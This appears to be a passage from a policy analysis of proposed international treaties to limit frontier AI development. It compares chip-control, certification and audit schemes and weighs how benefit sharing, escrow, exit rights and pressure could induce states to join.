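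The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could amend the treaty for everyone. States outside the council could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which council members would fund. The council could order an urgent inspection of a suspicious site in any member state, which would have 24 hours to grant access. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites.

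A state that refused to join could still rent chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members might ban this too. If members had credible evidence that an outsider was working towards superintelligence, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware as a last resort. Members could face the same measures under the same article, but an accused member would get a formal process, with five days to explain itself, unless the others had to act sooner in an emergency.

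Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a lighter arrangement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that countries enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so a country without large data centres would have little to regulate. The agency would also have a duty to spread AI's benefits, for example by helping with skills and computing infrastructure, but Belfield sets no minimum for this help.

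Belfield concedes that critics may call the chip agreement unfair, as they did the nuclear treaty, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The nuclear treaty's division was harsher, because it depended on a state's status on a date in 1967, which no later conduct could change, whereas any country could in principle qualify for chips by regulating them. But Belfield also explores a project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together. A country such as Kenya could then qualify for chips but still have no part in building the most advanced models.

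*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole countries instead of inspecting individual companies. Members could ban exports of AI hardware to uncertified countries and imports of goods those countries made with AI. A government would keep its own regulator and admit fewer foreign inspectors, which lowers C, the cost of joining. But a poor country could fail certification because its ministry was short of staff, even if its companies did nothing dangerous. AI has also spread so far through ordinary business since 2023 that the import ban could cover much of a country's trade. To be believable, the ban would have to be narrower, like the ozone treaty's.

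*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of AI development above a certain amount of compute. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Most developing countries would have very few obligations at first. They would also have little say, because few of them have such an institute. When governments launched an international network of these institutes in 2024, Kenya was the only founding member that was not a high-income country. The treaty's main benefit is greater safety, which countries that did not join would share.

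The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest to what developing states have asked for. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes. The report recommends duties that vary with a country's development and technical capacity, as under the climate convention. Development banks would set up AI funds and issue bonds, and borrowers that met agreed targets for technical capacity could get debt relief. The report notes that, relative to income per person, AI computing equipment often costs African countries 10 to 30 times what it costs developed ones.

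The World Internet Conference's recommendations include no amounts, deadlines or limits on AI training. Any sharing of technology would have to be "controllable and secure", which gives a supplier grounds to refuse almost anything. Giving states different duties, as climate treaties do, would be dangerous if the differences applied to the training limits, because one exempt data centre could host the training run that the treaty exists to prevent. It would be safer to vary the payments, deadlines and paperwork.

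| Proposal | Gives | Gets | Decides | Risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chip registers, inspections, limits on training and research | Permission to buy chips | Very little | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions, possibly attacks on AI projects |
| Belfield | National rules that meet an agency's standards | Advanced chips and some technical help | Some influence through the agency | Loss of advanced chips |
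| Trager and colleagues | National rules that pass certification | Trade with other members | Some influence over the standards | Loss of exports and AI hardware |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits of large AI projects | Greater safety | Little without a safety institute | Mostly diplomatic pressure |
| World Internet Conference | Duties that vary with capacity | Funds, training and some technology | A voice in a UN-centred system | Damage to its reputation |

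Emmanuel Macron has suggested making market access depend on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This would pressure companies instead of governments. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Call in November 2026, according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no common limits on risk.

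A government could impose this condition without a treaty or any AI industry of its own. But Google and Meta had not signed, so a country that applied the condition that month would have had to exclude both. A country with a large market could probably get them to sign, while one with a small market might just lose their services. The condition would also be more useful if a group of countries replaced "where appropriate" with tests that their own evaluators could run.

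### Resources, access and proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit sharing. Sponsors can share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems through an app, a programming interface or a downloadable model. They can also share financial proceeds, such as part of company profits or tax revenue.

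Whether sponsors offer chips, remote access to models or money affects who benefits. Chips mainly help a country's AI developers at first, and are of limited use without engineers and data. Remote access spares a country the cost of building a model, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. Money is the most flexible, because a government can spend it on chips, subscriptions or clean water. Sponsors may prefer to give something else because their own companies gain nothing if the money is spent on clean water.

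Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit sharing. One is that it may be redundant, because AI spreads through the market anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025. In the joining rule, anything an outsider can buy counts towards N, the value of staying out, so it gives a state no reason to join. But many people can't afford paid access. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year at that time, at least a fifth of average income in any low-income country.

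Benefit sharing may also be intractable because the companies and governments that would provide it have competing interests. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US export-credit bank approved only about $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. Geopolitical rivalry may further limit benefit sharing, since a government that restricts chip exports to protect its lead is unlikely to give many chips away.

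The danger that sharing technology could increase risks is more serious for a frontier AI treaty. Wider access could give criminals harmful tools. It could also bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. If so, the inducement to sign would work against the treaty's purpose.

The last objection is that sponsors may use the benefits to coerce recipients. Dennis and colleagues point out that this looks like a drawback to recipients who want independence but may look like an advantage to sponsors. A treaty needs some way to punish violations, so it may need benefits that sponsors can withdraw.

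| What sponsors share | Value to the recipient | Danger if misused | Can sponsors take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High with power and engineers, low without | High in large clusters | Not easily, unless they can switch them off remotely |
| Model weights | High for a state that can run and adapt them | High for the strongest models, since users can remove safeguards | No |
| Remote access | High for everyday use, with little independence | Lower, since the supplier can monitor use | Yes, at once |
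| Money | High, and the most flexible | Low, though it can buy chips | Only payments not yet made |
| Testing capacity | Moderate, but important for judging a treaty | Low, though testers learn how to draw out dangerous abilities | Access to models, yes; skills, no |

Testing capacity seems to be the best benefit to offer early. It adds little to a state's ability to build frontier AI, and it lets a government check the treaty sponsors' warnings for itself. But it would not satisfy a state that wants a computing industry.

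### Access that a sponsor can take back

Remote access gives sponsors the most control, because they can refuse dangerous requests and end the service if a member hides a data centre. But the member knows that sponsors could also end it after an unrelated dispute over trade or a UN vote. If sponsors hand over model weights instead, the member no longer has this worry, but the sponsors can't take the weights back if it breaks the rules.

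Even a modest yearly risk of losing access adds up. In the earlier example of the joining rule, access was worth 100 to a state, membership brought 5 in added safety and 30 in burdens, and staying out was worth 20. The state would sign if it expected to receive more than 45 of the 100. Suppose the access is worth 10 a year for ten years, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the sponsor will end it for good without cause. The state can expect about 59, so it signs. If the yearly chance is one in five, it can expect only about 36, so it refuses.

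Another weakness of open weights as an inducement is that states outside the treaty can download them too, so they do not reward membership. Sponsors could send weights only to members, but a single leak would make them available to everyone.

A halt in AI development would make existing open weights more valuable. Newer models normally soon overtake a downloaded one, but if nobody could train larger models, a good downloaded model might stay close to the best available for years. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained above the limit they propose by mid-2025, and expect many to be freely available. Their draft would let people keep using these models, because stopping them is not feasible, and would ban only large amounts of further training. A country with enough chips could therefore keep a capable system whether or not it had signed.

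Chips fall between weights and remote access in how much control sponsors keep. Sponsors cannot easily recall chips after delivery, but Belfield notes that they soon become outdated, so a recipient that wants to keep up must buy newer ones. This gives the recipient a few secure years and the sponsors regular opportunities to reward compliance.

New chip designs could give the sponsors much more control. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving an electronic certificate. Scher and colleagues' draft also allows for chips that the American and Chinese council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. A member that bought such chips would depend on the council almost as much as if it were renting them.

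### Making promises harder to break

Sponsors could have a neutral body provide access to AI models. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large power reactor, for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An AI equivalent could run permitted models in its own data centres and serve any member in good standing.

This would protect recipients only if the sponsors could not switch off the neutral body's chips. If the chips needed regular certificates from Washington, Washington could stop them by withholding the certificates. Belfield discusses chips that begin a training run only when several parties approve it. A neutral body could use a similar system to keep its chips running unless four of six keyholders, including two from recipient states, agreed to stop them. Sponsors would reasonably worry that the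 chips would also keep running if somebody seized the building.

A neutral body that stored model weights would also have to protect them from theft. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A small international agency would need a lot of help from the sponsors to do better, and that help could make it less neutral.

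Scher and colleagues mention an option that would give a few non-frontier states unusual leverage. The United States and China could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. A host might also threaten to do this if it didn't receive the access it was promised. But the two powers would choose the hosts, and would probably avoid any that seemed likely to make that threat.

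Payments into escrow would compensate members for broken promises. The sponsors would deposit money with a third party, and a member would receive it if the access did not arrive. Suppose they deposited 40 for the state in the example. It would sign if

100p + 40(1 − p) + 5 − 30 > 20

The deposit lowers the necessary p from 45% to about 8%. Sponsors that delivered would get their money back, so their main cost would be having it tied up.

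With escrow, it is hard to decide who broke the agreement. A sponsor that cut off access would probably accuse the recipient of a violation, and an independent panel would have to rule on the dispute, perhaps using secret intelligence. Cash is also a poor substitute for chips if the sponsors control the whole chip supply.

Early delivery alone would not keep a state in the treaty, as the earlier example showed, but both sides could act in stages. With ten equal stages, the state in the example would risk losing about 3 at each stage instead of 30 at once. This would suit chip registration, which is easy to divide into stages, better than closing a national research programme, which is not easy to divide.

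Scher and colleagues consider a timetable that would make the sponsors go first. Countries would declare clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, or their equivalent, within ten days, and clusters of more than 10,000 within the next thirty. Most of the first declarations would presumably come from the United States and China, so poorer countries could see whether the two powers complied before acting themselves. But the delay would give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

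Votes on the governing council would mainly protect members against changes in the terms. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could lower the limit for unregistered clusters from 16 chips to eight, and only council members could veto the change. Sponsors that saw frontier AI as a threat to their survival would not let a majority of other states set the training limits. They might accept a second council that gave recipients equal votes and decided only whether a member had lost its right to access. This council could release the escrow money, but it could not force a government to issue an export licence.

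**Exit rights** would help even a state that expected to be cheated. For the state that faces a one-in-five chance each year of losing its access, joining is worth about 11 (36 + 5 − 30) if it must go on complying after a cut-off, compared with 20 for staying out. If it can leave and return to its original position, its costs stop when its access does. It can then expect about 40, which is 36% of the 75 that full membership would bring plus 64% of the 20 it would have had outside. This assumes that the costs are spread evenly over the years. A state that had closed its research programme at the start could not recover its engineers by leaving.

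Scher and colleagues' draft would let a state withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving 12 months' notice, but the state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If this lowered the example state's payoff by 30, leaving would make sense only after an early cut-off. Joining would then be worth about 16 to it, less than the 20 it gets by staying out. The rule is meant to prevent a state from joining, buying chips and then leaving to build dangerous AI. A compromise could let a state leave quickly if the sponsors had failed to deliver, and let it keep its chips as long as inspectors could still monitor them.

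General treaty law already gives members some protection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by another member's serious breach may suspend the treaty between the two of them. This right is of little use if the promise of access is too vague to break, so a treaty would need to state amounts and dates.

Finke offers a different kind of protection by making the limits temporary. They would apply for a fixed period, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements covered by an earlier study. Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty with no end date because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. A fixed period would be easier for an ambitious state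 to accept, but companies might spend it preparing to race as soon as the limits expired.

### Inducements or pressure

One argument for inducements is that sponsors need a state's cooperation after it signs. A government that gains from the treaty has more reason to pay its inspectors and search its ports for smuggled chips. Inducements may also make a national frontier programme less attractive. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state may do better by accepting a credible promise of shared benefits than by entering an expensive race it would probably lose.

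Critics can reply that such incentives strengthen the states that sponsors want to restrain, and encourage others to hold out for more. This is a good argument against giving away large chip clusters or the strongest models, but a much weaker one against providing testing staff, supervised remote access or modest payments, which do little to help a country build frontier AI. Sponsors could also discourage holdouts by publishing one set of terms for all countries in similar circumstances.

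Pressuring states to join requires less from the sponsors, and it can work on states that do not trust them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The task force has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its rules. Chip suppliers could threaten states outside the treaty in much the same way.

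Threats can get a country to sign a treaty or pass a law more easily than they can get it to make a real effort to comply. The task force itself has found that many countries pass the required laws and then struggle to enforce them. Belfield adds that denying countries chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip-making and algorithms that need less computing power.

The threat of force could make cooperation harder still. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would give the American and Chinese governments the location of every registered cluster, and the treaty would authorise attacks on clusters in extreme cases. A government that feared either power might therefore hide its chips, even if it had no wish to build dangerous AI. So denying chips to outsiders seems easier to defend than threatening to bomb their clusters, though sponsors that expected a catastrophe would probably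 want to keep both options.

### Starting with a few powers

A small group could act first and seek wider membership later. Belfield thinks the chip agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to participate actively, because they control the most important steps in chip production. Finke assumes that NATO members and China would sign first and press others to follow. Such a group could agree faster than 190 governments, and no outside bloc could delay the treaty to get better terms. The Financial Action Task Force also began small, with 16 members in 1989.

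How long a small group of founders could manage alone depends on how large a cluster it takes to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s without much local help. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third each year, founders that began by watching for clusters of 10,000 H100s would have to watch for clusters as small as about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four.

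On these figures, the founders would have roughly two years before they needed help from police and customs officers in many other countries. A successful ban on AI research would extend that period, and a breakthrough in algorithms would shorten it. Two years is long enough to justify starting without everyone, especially if the danger is close, but too short to postpone deciding what later members will get, given that WHO members have already spent more than a year on the terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines.

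The founders could write those terms into the first text, specifying amounts of access and reserved council seats, with money already in escrow. Other states might still wait to see whether the founders kept their promises. Waiting would be sensible, but it could leave too few inspectors when they were needed. To discourage it, the founders could set an end date for the promised access and start each state's share on the day it joined, so that a state would lose a year of benefits for each year it delayed.
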